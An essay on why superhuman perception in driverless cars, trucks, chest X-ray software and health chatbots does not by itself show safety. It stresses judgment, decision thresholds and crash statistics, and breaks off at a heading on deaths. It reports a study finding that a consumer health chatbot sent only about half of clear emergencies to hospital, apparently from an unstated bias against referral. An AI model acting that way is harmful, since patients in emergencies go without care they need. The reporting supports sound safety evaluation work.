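# Superhuman Perception and Trustworthy Judgment in AI Safety Arguments

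## Perception, judgment and the argument that connects them

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which Waymo reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

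Some AI systems detect things that people miss, such as a dark object far down a road at night or a faint shadow on an X-ray. Others hold more facts than any person could memorise. Developers and their supporters often cite this advantage as a reason to think a system is safe, and sometimes it is a good reason. It did not help on the flooded road, where the car detected the water but drove in anyway.

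Perception means detecting, locating and identifying objects, signals or abnormalities. For a chatbot, which has little to perceive, the equivalent ability is recall, which means producing stored facts on request, as when a language model answers an exam question. Judgment comes between registering the facts and acting on them. It includes predicting what will happen next, weighing priorities, choosing, and recognising when to stop or ask. Judgment in this sense does not require consciousness or wisdom. A fixed rule that stops a car at any standing water counts as judgment, and on some roads it would be good judgment.

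### The argument and its missing premise

Written out, the argument is short:

1. The system perceives, or recalls, better than people do.
2. Many human errors are lapses of attention or gaps in knowledge.
3. Therefore the system is safer than people.

Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, comes close to stating the argument in one line on its product page, which says that constant awareness of its surroundings gives the company's system "a safety advantage over even the best human drivers". Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) gives the detail behind premise 1. It describes a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, with a range of more than 450 metres, and radar that keeps tracking vehicles through dust and fog. It also calls superhuman perception "the bedrock of safe, scalable, around-the-clock freight operations". For premise 2, Aurora's *The road never sleeps*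 says that 37% of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen at night, attributes this to low visibility and fatigue, and adds that the company's system works "without ever getting tired".

In medical imaging, the advantage is usually in sensitivity, the share of real diseases or hazards that a system detects. The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes ChestLink, software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit's *How a small team in Vilnius beat Silicon Valley* claims that ChestLink can match or exceed the sensitivity of human radiologists "without any compromises on patient safety". The company bases this claim on trials, current deployments and outside validation, as well as the sensitivity figure.

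In the safety argument for a medical chatbot, recall takes the place of perception, but safe advice requires more than recall. A language model that answers more exam questions correctly than most doctors has fewer gaps in its knowledge, and its advice should be safer because such gaps often lead to bad medical advice. When a person describes chest pain, however, the chatbot also has to ask about the symptom they left out, or end the conversation and send them to a hospital.

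The conclusion does not follow in any of these versions, because a driver who sees everything but chooses badly satisfies both premises and is not safe. In the 2023 lecture *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, put "Human drivers are bad, so computers will be safe" at the top of a list of what people mean by "safe". In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Such drivers might rely entirely on their quick reactions and show poor judgment about keeping out of danger. The roads could become more dangerous than they are now, although nobody could point to a specific technical fault. The flooded road is a clearer example of bad judgment alone, since Koopman's young drivers also miss subtle clues to hazards, which is partly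 a failure of perception.

So the argument also needs a premise that its users tend to leave unstated, which is that the system's judgment is good enough. It need not be as good as a person's, since a system that chooses somewhat worse than a careful driver could still be safer overall if its poor choices add less harm than its better perception prevents. Showing this requires comparing those two amounts of harm, and measurements of sensor range or sensitivity are not enough to do that.

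Someone defending the short version can reasonably reply that better perception makes judgment easier. Aurora, for example, argues that its lidar measures the speed of distant objects directly, which reduces uncertainty before planning begins and lets the truck brake well before a human driver would have perceived the hazard. This seems right for a stationary lorry in the lane, where the correct action is obvious once the lorry is in view and nearly all the difficulty is in seeing it early. The reply is less convincing where the correct action depends on things that a longer view does not reveal, such as whether a pedestrian will step out or how deep the water is. Its strength therefore depends on how many dangerous situations resemble the stationary lorry.

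Premise 2 also needs some care. *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, from the trade association NetChoice, counts the 12,429 deaths in US alcohol-impaired-driving crashes in 2023, together with deaths from distraction and tiredness, as "failures of human attention". But alcohol impairs a driver's choices as well as attention, so replacing a drunk driver with a computer that does not get drunk does not by itself supply a sober driver's judgment. A speeding driver, too, may have seen the road clearly. In the US figures for 2019 that Koopman cites, alcohol was a factor in 28% of fatal crashes, speed in 26%, distraction in 9% and drowsiness in 2%, with some crashes counted under more than one heading.

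### From sensing to handing over

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, divides up what a driver does more exactly. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes a study in which IIHS researchers read the files of police-reported crashes and sorted the drivers' errors into sensing and perceiving, predicting, planning and deciding, and execution, with a separate category for drivers who were drunk, ill or asleep. For automated systems, it helps to split sensing and perceiving into two stages. Sensing means that a signal from the object reaches the sensors, and identifying means that the system works out what the object is and where. An automated system may also hand over to a human, a stage missing from the IIHS list because a person driving alone has nobody to hand over to.

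Perception covers sensing and identifying, while judgment covers predicting, choosing and deciding whether to hand over. Acting means physically carrying out the choice, and a system can fail there too, by braking too weakly or steering too far.

IIHS illustrates the stages with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The automated system at first struggled to identify her at the side of the road. Once it had identified her, it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, and when she did, it failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre. Better perception might have let the system identify her sooner, and the extra time might have mattered, but the system would still have had to predict that she would cross.

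Chest X-ray software goes through the same stages. The X-ray machine does the sensing, and the software identifies a shadow as an abnormality. The prediction is what the shadow would mean for this patient if nobody treated it. The choice is whether to call the image normal, and the action is issuing the report. ChestLink avoids much of the middle of this sequence by handing over early. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the software leaves the X-ray to the hospital's radiologist if there is the "slightest suspicion" of an abnormality. Because it can only issue a normal report or pass the image on, it never has to work out what an abnormality means for the patient, so it needs much less judgment than a full diagnosis would.

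It does not remove judgment altogether, because somebody has to set what engineers call the decision threshold, the level of suspicion at which a system acts. ChestLink's threshold is strict. In one study that Oxipit describes, the software could have reported on 28% of the normal X-rays by itself, and in another, at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, on 36.4%. Most of the healthy patients' images would still have gone to a radiologist. A looser threshold would save radiologists more time but miss more disease, and better image quality would not determine the right balance between the two. People decide that balance in advance and build it into the software.

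A Danish study separates identifying from the later stages. Louis Lind Plesner and his colleagues compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. They wanted to find a suitable threshold and, according to a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), to learn whether the tool's mistakes differed in quality from the radiologists'. *Study finds that AI tool can help rule out abnormal pathology* (Dubinsky, 2024) reports that the tool, set to a sensitivity of 95.4% or higher, missed critical findings no more often than the radiologists' reports did. Its mistakes were clinically more severe, however, and Plesner's explanation was that the radiologists had read each image in light of the patient's clinical situation. A count of misses measures identification but not how much each miss matters, which depends on the patient.

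### Where the line blurs

Real systems do not always separate these stages. Aurora's perception software includes a component for objects that fit no known category, such as a dropped couch. It calculates what Aurora calls an avoidance score from each object's dimensions, likely material and motion. A cinder block scores high. The software marks a tumbleweed as soft, meaning the truck can run over it if traffic prevents a lane change. Outside El Paso, the same component gave a high score to a charred trailer, an object it had not been trained on, and the truck steered around it. Aurora classes all this as perception, but by the definitions above the score is partly judgment, because it depends on what would happen in a collision and how much that would matter.

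The difficulty is greatest in end-to-end driving, where engineers train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network may have no component that outputs "pedestrian, forty metres ahead" for a separate planner to use. After a crash, investigators cannot simply read a log to learn whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected her and steered badly. One might conclude that the distinction between perception and judgment does not apply to such a system.

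A system's behaviour can reveal whether an error comes from perception or judgment, even when its internal design does not. Suppose that engineers send an end-to-end car down the same road dry and then flooded. If it slows only when the road is flooded, information about the water is reaching the controls in some form. If it still drives into the water, even when the test is repeated in daylight with the water plainly visible, the problem is not a lack of clear sensing. More generally, engineers can vary how visible a danger is while holding the danger constant, and then vary the danger while holding its visibility constant. If an error disappears as visibility improves, it is probably an error of perception. If it persists, the most likely explanation is poor judgment, though a fault in the brakes or steering is also possible.

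With this method, a single run cannot show whether a car that does not react to a hazard missed it or registered it and dismissed it. Only repeated trials with an easier view of the hazard can show this, and for rare events most of those trials have to be run in simulation.

Aurora takes a related approach with trucks whose software still has distinct parts. It tests the perception components by themselves, including with sensors disabled, and then tests the whole system with motion planning included. The company does this because a small shift in a distant object's estimated position can change which side the truck passes on. Aurora calls superhuman perception its bedrock, but it also checks what its trucks do with what they perceive. Unlike the lidar's range, those checks bear on the missing premise.

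### Safety cases and the evidence in them

A safety argument is a chain of claims and evidence meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is such an argument written out in full by the developer, with its evidence, so that others can review it. Koopman describes it as a "transparent argument based on evidence" and adds that developers should keep revising it with feedback from the field. ITS International's *Aurora starts driverless delivery Texas* reports that Aurora completed a safety case before its trucks began driverless operation. It would be unfair to judge that safety case by a line of advertising on a product page. However, the short argument from perception to safety tends to reappear in summaries. The same trade-press article credits sensors that can see beyond the length of four football fields with "enabling it to safely operate on the highway".

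A safety case can use very different kinds of evidence. Capability evidence measures how well a system perceives or recalls. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a good example, a study of ChestLink involving 1,529 patients. The software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, against 72.3% for the radiologists' reports. The gap was much smaller for abnormalities classed as critical, at 99.8% against 93.5%. These figures strongly support premise 1. The study was retrospective, so the researchers compared readings of existing images and could not observe whether any patient would have fared better.

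Outcome evidence measures the harm that occurs when a system is in use. It supports a different argument, that the system is safe because it has been observed to cause less harm. Waymo argues this way when it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a human benchmark, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Using that figure requires no assumptions about the cars' judgment, because the crash count already includes the effects of both their judgment and their perception.

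The argument from outcomes assumes that the human benchmark is fair and that future driving will resemble the driving already measured. Koopman points out that any software update or expansion into new areas can weaken the second assumption. Waymo itself does not rely on its crash record alone. It calls the crash figures a "retrospective validation" and says it evaluates readiness through its safety case.

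Advocates often combine the argument about attention with the argument from crash records. NetChoice begins with drunk and distracted drivers, states that automation "removes that failure mode from the vehicle entirely", and then cites Waymo's crash record. If the record is sound, the point about attention may help to explain it. For a new system without a record, only the point about attention remains, and the premise about judgment is again missing. A good record also does not rule out a particular defect of judgment in conditions that a fleet rarely meets, such as the flooding behind Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles.

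## How much safety better detection can buy: the arithmetic

A system can respond wrongly to a hazard in two ways. It can miss the hazard, or it can detect the hazard and then do the wrong thing. Let m be the chance that the system misses a hazard, and let j be the chance that it acts wrongly on a hazard it has detected. Of all the hazards it meets, the system misses a share m. It detects the remaining share, 1 − m, and acts wrongly on a fraction j of those. The sum is H, the chance of a wrong response:

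H = m + (1 − m)j

The formula gives a crude but reasonable first estimate of how much a fall in m improves safety. It counts every miss as a wrong response, although a car sometimes passes an unseen hazard by luck. It also leaves out false alarms and treats j as a constant.

### A hundredfold gain in detection

All the percentages in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| | m | j | H |
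|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with ordinary detection | 1% | 0.5% | 1.495% |
| Machine with superhuman detection | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.510% |
| Attentive person | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.400% |
| Less attentive person | 1% | 0.1% | 1.099% |

Superhuman detection cuts the machine's misses by a factor of a hundred, but its wrong responses fall only by a factor of about three. Misses caused two thirds of the wrong responses before the improvement and 2% afterwards. Even perfect detection would only reduce H to 0.5%, while halving j would reduce it to 0.26%.

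The attentive person is safer than the superhuman machine despite missing thirty times as many hazards. The less attentive person makes choices just as good as the attentive person's but is less safe than the machine. So whether a machine that sees better is also safer depends on its j and on which person it replaces, neither of which is in a sensor specification.

We can use the same arithmetic to work out how much poor judgment good perception can offset. The machine is safer than a given person as long as its j stays below (H_person − m)/(1 − m). For the superhuman machine in the table, that limit is 0.39% against the attentive person and 1.09% against the less attentive one. Its judgment could therefore be almost four times as error-prone as the attentive person's, or nearly eleven times as error-prone as the less attentive person's, and the machine would still be safer. That margin is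 large, but someone has to measure j to know whether the machine is within it.

Better detection may also lower j, since seeing a hazard earlier leaves more time to choose. If it halved j in the example, the overall gain would be almost sixfold instead of threefold.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four end-to-end driving networks on recordings of real driving, checking each planned path against where other road users actually went. Depending on the network, 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions involved an object that the network had not detected. Perfect detection could therefore have prevented at most about a fifth of the collisions. These were research systems and nobody drove the planned paths, so the proportions may be quite different for a commercial fleet.

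*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulator study, found an even more lopsided split. It added a vehicle to recorded street scenes that the car would hit in about four seconds unless it braked or steered. Two planners of that period, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 88.6% and 92.5% of runs when the car followed the network's plan directly. Yet at distances of 5 to 25 metres, UniAD detected the inserted vehicle between 83% and 98% of the time, depending on the type of scene. Even if m is as high as 17%, the formula puts j at about 86% for UniAD. The true m was probably lower, because the planner had many chances to detect the vehicle and needed to succeed in only some of them.

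### Why a miss rate means little by itself

The value of m depends both on the sensors and on how much evidence the system requires before it treats something as a hazard. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on electronic signals in the 1950s, separates these two factors.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with an observer on a foggy street at night who hears what might be footsteps. The observer combines all the clues into one number, the strength of the evidence. This number varies between occasions even when the situation is the same, but it tends to be higher when somebody is there. Plotting it for many occasions gives two bell curves, one for "nobody there" and one for "somebody there", with the second shifted toward stronger evidence. Where the curves overlap, the evidence is ambiguous and some errors are unavoidable.

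The distance between the centres of the two curves, divided by their common spread, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the observer can tell a hazard from a non-hazard. The decision threshold is the point on the evidence scale above which the observer answers "yes". Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms without changing d′.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with mammograms. In its example, a radiologist who acts on any probability of cancer above 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises these figures to 95 and 50. Calculating d′ from each pair gives about 1.7 and 1.6, so the lower threshold makes the radiologist more willing to act but practically no better at telling who has cancer.

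A low miss rate is therefore easy to obtain. A detector with a d′ of 3, again as an illustration, gives a false alarm on 25% of harmless cases when its threshold is set to miss 1% of hazards. Lowering the threshold until it misses only 0.01% looks like the hundredfold improvement in the table, but it raises the false-alarm rate to 76%. Cutting misses that far without adding false alarms would take a d′ of about 4.4, which would be a real advance in perception. Anyone who quotes a miss rate needs to quote the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

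Landy also derives where the threshold should be, which depends on how common the signal is and on what each kind of right and wrong answer is worth. In airport baggage screening, bombs are extremely rare, which favours a strict threshold, but missing a bomb is a disaster, which favours a lenient one.

Better perception does make judgment easier here. As d′ grows, the two curves overlap less, and a badly placed threshold causes fewer errors. With a large enough d′, almost any sensible threshold will do. This helps only in deciding whether the hazard is there, not what to do about it.

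### What the threshold should be

Suppose a system estimates the probability p that a hazard is real and must either act or hold back. If it acts, it risks a false alarm, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds back, it risks leaving a real hazard without a response, and the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

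p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This version assumes that correct responses have zero cost, but *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that any reasonable set of costs for a two-way choice also reduces to a single threshold. Only the ratio between the costs matters. Elkan also points out that the right action may be the one suited to the less likely state of affairs. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

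Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed hazard does 10. The system should then act when the probability of a hazard is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the true probability is 20% and the system estimates it exactly, it should act, because the expected harm is 0.8 units if it acts and 2 units if it holds back. If the system has the same estimate but treats the two errors as equally bad, its threshold is 50%, so it holds back, and the expected harm is two and a half times what it should have been. A better sensor cannot fix this, because the estimate is already correct.

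A study of medical triage suggests that something similar happens in practice. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written cases and found that it sent only about 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and to several stronger models. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models would assign the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. But most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often such cases were emergencies.

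When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of the failure to refer emergencies came from an unstated preference against referring people.

But wrong weights are probably not the whole explanation. Changing only the threshold would have caught more emergencies but also raised more false alarms. Even at its own false-alarm rate, the service caught fewer emergencies than it could have using GPT-5-mini's probabilities, and the researchers suggest that it may not have applied a consistent set of priorities. They could not test the service itself because the version in the original study is no longer available. The main comparison also included only 64 emergency cases, all variations on written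 vignettes.

A system can also have the right probability and the right costs and still choose an action that doesn't follow from them. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small language models on simple choices with stated costs. In one, a struggling student might drop out, unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000. When asked for just a probability and an action, every model chose an action that did not follow from its own stated probability in between a quarter and a half of its decisions. When the researchers left out a cost needed for the decision, the models seldom detected the omission.

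This weakness is much smaller in better models. Three of the six models erred in only 5% to 8% of decisions when told to reason step by step, and other work cited in the same paper finds the strongest models fairly coherent. Training on worked examples of decisions also reduced the error in all six. The training targets kept each model's own probability estimates, so the models improved in how they used those estimates.

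The right weights depend on local conditions, so a system cannot discover one set that is correct everywhere. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language-model triage for primary care in Nigeria, scores the same decisions under three sets of penalties. One set is for places with plenty of hospital capacity and gives a penalty of 50 for treating an emergency locally. Another is for places where hospitals are nearly full and puts the heavy penalty on sending patients to hospital who did not need to go. The same recommendation can therefore be right in one district and wrong in the next, even when the patient and the probability of serious illness are the same.

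Many real decisions offer a third option: finding out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors, who should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and order a test in between. A car that slows down to get a better look at something does much the same.

### When extra detections make things worse

The formula for H assumes that every miss is a wrong response, so under that formula fewer misses can never do harm. Without that assumption, let a be the average harm when the system misses an object and b the average harm when it detects the object and reacts. The average harm per object is then ma + (1 − m)b, and cutting m helps only if b is smaller than a.

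For a pedestrian, b is almost certainly smaller, but for an empty plastic bag on a motorway it may not be. Suppose that driving over the bag leads to a crash 0.1% of the time and braking hard for it leads to one 0.5% of the time. A car that brakes hard for every bag it detects, but misses half of them, crashes in 0.30% of encounters. With sensors that miss only 1%, the same car crashes in about 0.50%, so the remedy is to stop braking for bags.

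False detections have the same effect. Engineers call braking for something that is not there "phantom braking". Suppose a lower threshold produces 1,000 extra braking events, of which 10 are for real hazards. If each justified stop prevents 50 units of harm and each phantom stop causes 1 unit, the change prevents 500 units and causes 990. Only 1% of the extra detections were correct, and with these amounts of harm the rule above requires about 2%.

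According to *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the standard scores for detection software treat all errors equally, so they do not reflect this trade-off. The paper proposes measuring a false detection by how much speed the car needlessly loses, and a miss by how hard the car would need to brake once it had to react to the object.

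False alarms also limit how far a simple add-on can make up for bad planning. Xiong and colleagues attached to UniAD a small monitor that estimated the risk of a collision and stopped the car when the risk was high. In the NeuroNCAP scenes, this cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7% without changing the planner's perception. But every scene contained a vehicle on a collision course, so stopping was seldom a mistake. On recordings of ordinary driving, a monitor set to give one false alarm every two minutes still missed about half of the planned collisions. Passengers would not accept a car that stopped needlessly that often, and the researchers do not claim that their braking policy is ready for the road.

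Better detection can also change how people use a system. H is a rate per hazard, so total harm also depends on how many hazards the system meets and how fast it is travelling when it meets them. In the first table, superhuman detection cut H by a factor of 2.9. If the operator then sent the trucks out on foggy nights and they met three times as many hazards, the total number of wrong responses would rise slightly. But if a person would otherwise have driven the same load on the same night, the hazards are not additional, and the system should be compared with that person. The worry applies to trips nobody would have made without the new sensors, and to higher speeds.

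### Errors that cluster

An average j of 0.5% could mean that the system has a small chance of acting wrongly on any hazard, or that it handles nearly all hazards well and a few very badly. If 99 of every 100 hazards are routine, with a j of 0.1%, and the other one is unusual, with a j of 40%, the average is still about 0.5%.

The difference shows when the system moves to a city where 5 of every 100 hazards are unusual. There, the same machine's average j and its H are both about 2.1%, even though its detection is still superhuman and its sensors would pass a test in the new city. The less attentive person from the first table, who was twice as dangerous as the machine, is now about half as dangerous, if that person is as good at handling unusual hazards as routine ones.

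The planners in the NeuroNCAP study behaved somewhat like this. On the original recordings, which contain no crashes, VAD's planned path led to a collision within three seconds only 0.11% of the time. In the critical scenes, it crashed in 92.5% of runs. The two figures measure different things, because the car never followed the plan in the original recordings, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the crashes to the difference between the critical scenes and the driving the networks were trained on. Planners that learn from ordinary traffic see very few emergencies, so one would expect them to make their worst choices in emergencies.

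Misses can cluster too. *EPSM* (2025) describes a simulation in which a car's perception software never detects a vehicle coming from the left at a junction on a collision course. The software's overall detection score, which combines misses and false detections across all objects, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 out of 1 because the software detects most of the other objects. The paper's own safety score, which accounts for how close the undetected vehicle is, falls from 0.74 to 0.04. Such scores are a better guide to m for the hazards that matter, but they do not measure j. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which proposes a similar score, states that a good result does not guarantee a safe system, since the score evaluates only perception.

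### When the inference holds

H rises with both m and j, so a machine that misses fewer hazards than a person, and acts wrongly on no larger a share of those it detects, must have a lower H. This argument needs good evidence of how the two values of j compare, but not their exact values. The comparison has to cover the mix of hazards where the machine will work, at the threshold it will use. The false alarms at that threshold must also do less harm than the avoided misses would have done, and the operator must not cancel the gain by increasing speed or exposure.

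The argument from perception is strongest when the system has one fixed response to every detection and that response is always correct. Then j is zero and H equals m, so making detection a hundred times better makes wrong responses a hundred times rarer.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested something close to this. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that used the two planners' own detections. The rule kept the car at the same speed and braked if there was an object in the lane less than two seconds ahead. With a stationary vehicle in the lane, the rule crashed in 9.6% of runs using UniAD's detections and 6.0% using VAD's. In the same scenes, UniAD's own plans crashed 87.8% of the time and VAD's 96.2%. Braking was the correct response to a stationary vehicle, so the rule's success depended almost entirely on the quality of the detections.

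Under the same rule, the car crashed every time the other vehicle came head-on or from the side. Braking cannot prevent a collision with an oncoming car that has drifted into the lane, however early the system detects it. A vehicle crossing from the side could enter the monitored strip of road too late for braking to help. The response was still fixed but no longer correct, so better detection of the oncoming car would not have helped.

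ChestLink is closer to the stationary vehicle because it passes every suspicious X-ray to a radiologist. High sensitivity is therefore much better evidence of safety for ChestLink than for a car, and a false alarm mainly takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

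## What crash and disengagement data show

Most of the values of m and j used above were illustrative. Records of real crashes give a rough idea of where human drivers fail, and in 2020 IIHS used such records to estimate how many crashes better perception could prevent.

### The forecast of 2020

IIHS researchers took more than 5,000 crashes from a national survey by NHTSA. The crashes were fairly serious. Emergency medical services came to the scene of each one, and at least one vehicle needed towing. The researchers counted distraction, a blocked view and late recognition of a hazard as sensing and perceiving errors. They counted misjudging a gap in traffic as a predicting error, and driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely as planning and deciding errors.

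Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of the crashes and incapacitated drivers for another 10%. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40%, but that figure is not directly comparable because, unlike the 23%, it includes crashes in which another kind of error also played a part.

To turn these shares into a forecast, the researchers assumed that every vehicle on the road was automated, had perfect sensors and never malfunctioned, but otherwise made decisions as people do, even about speeding. On those assumptions, about a third of crashes would disappear and the rest might still happen.

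The IIHS forecast estimates how many crashes perfect perception and constant alertness would prevent if judgment stayed the same. It may be somewhat low. If a driver was speeding and also noticed a stopped car too late, IIHS counted the crash among the two thirds that might remain, even though noticing the car earlier might have prevented it. However, assuming perfect sensors raises the estimate.

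Developers objected to the assumption about decisions. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies, said the industry was programming its cars to avoid a much wider range of errors, including poor evasive manoeuvres (Bellon, *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*). The consortium estimated that automated cars designed this way could avoid about 72% of crashes. It also called calculating such rates "fundamentally speculative", a criticism that applies to its own estimate too.

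The two sides hardly disagreed about perception. If both estimates refer to the same crashes, the increase from 33% to 72% comes from better prediction, choice and execution, and accounts for more than half of the benefit the industry expected. IIHS itself had said that cars could prevent more crashes if their designers put safety ahead of riders' preferences, for example by making the cars drive more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians. In 2020, nobody could know whether companies would build cars that way or whether it would work.

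### Fifty million miles without a driver

Six years later there were enough driverless miles to calculate a crash rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

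The researchers spent most of their effort making the two counts comparable. NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. People, by contrast, don't report roughly half of all crashes to the police. The researchers read the companies' narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on the answer, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. They counted every "maybe" as a crash.

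Waymo's estimated crash rate depends heavily on a subjective judgment about whether a person would have reported each crash. After the researchers removed incidents on private land and other irrelevant reports, 372 driverless Waymo crashes remained. Counting all of them would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. The researchers judged 308 of them too minor for a person to report. About 139 of those 308 would have to be misjudged for Waymo's rate to reach the human rate.

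It seems unlikely that there were that many mistakes. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes that the researchers set aside as too minor had some police involvement, according to the reports. Adding back 16% of Waymo's 308 such crashes would still leave its crash rate about 44% below the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues also broke the crashes down by type. The rates below are per million miles, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences that fit the data.

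| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Hitting another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side and angle collisions | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
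| Single-vehicle crashes | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The 91% reduction is based on only two crashes, the data on being hit from behind are compatible with no difference, and three crashes with cyclists are too few to support any conclusion.

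Waymo's cars did the hitting in 2 of their 15 rear-end crashes. When one human driver rear-ends another, one hits and the other is hit, so human drivers as a group divide evenly between the two roles. If both roles were equally likely for Waymo's cars, a split at least this favourable would occur about 0.4% of the time. Easier roads could explain why Waymo had fewer rear-end crashes of both kinds, but they would not obviously explain why its cars so rarely did the hitting.

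Waymo may have driven on easier roads than the human drivers did, which would bias the overall figure in its favor. It served only part of each urban region, while the human figures cover the whole region. Both sets of figures exclude freeways because Waymo did not yet use them without a driver. Even so, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Correcting for this would require mileage by speed limit, which nobody has.

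The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. An empty car can still hit something, but it has no occupants to injure, so this matters more for the 81% reduction in injury crashes than for the 68% figure. Nobody was hurt in 25 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo, compared with 18 of the 33 with people on board.

The Austin sample was too small to support a firm conclusion. Waymo's crash rate there was 3% above the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48% below the human rate. The findings also don't cover other companies. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the researchers' standard, but it did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

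Teoh and colleagues add that "simply having lower crash rates than humans does not mean" that a deployment is safe. The human average they use includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Because it reflects how people actually drive, it is the right comparison for asking whether Waymo has reduced crashes, but an attentive and careful driver would be a harder standard to beat.

### Waymo's larger record

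Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles, 271.3 million to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, compared with 58 predicted by its human benchmark, a reduction of 95%. They had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with about 1,024 predicted, a reduction of 82%. Waymo (2026) had reported similar reductions, 94% and 82%, for the first 220 million miles, up to March.

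The 82% is very close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found for injury crashes, even though the two benchmarks for human drivers are quite different. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report explains part of the gap, but the same correction would raise 1.27 to only about 1.9. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because dense areas tend to have more crashes. The IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

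Waymo's count of its own crashes is also broader, since it includes any alleged injury. These differences roughly cancel in the overall comparison, which makes the conclusion of a large reduction more convincing, but they do not cancel in each city. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest in any of Waymo's cities. In the IIHS study, which counts crashes of every severity, San Francisco's reduction is 35%, the smallest of the three cities with a useful amount of data. A regulator in San Francisco should be cautious about relying on either number.

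Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%, so empty cars are unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

### Deaths

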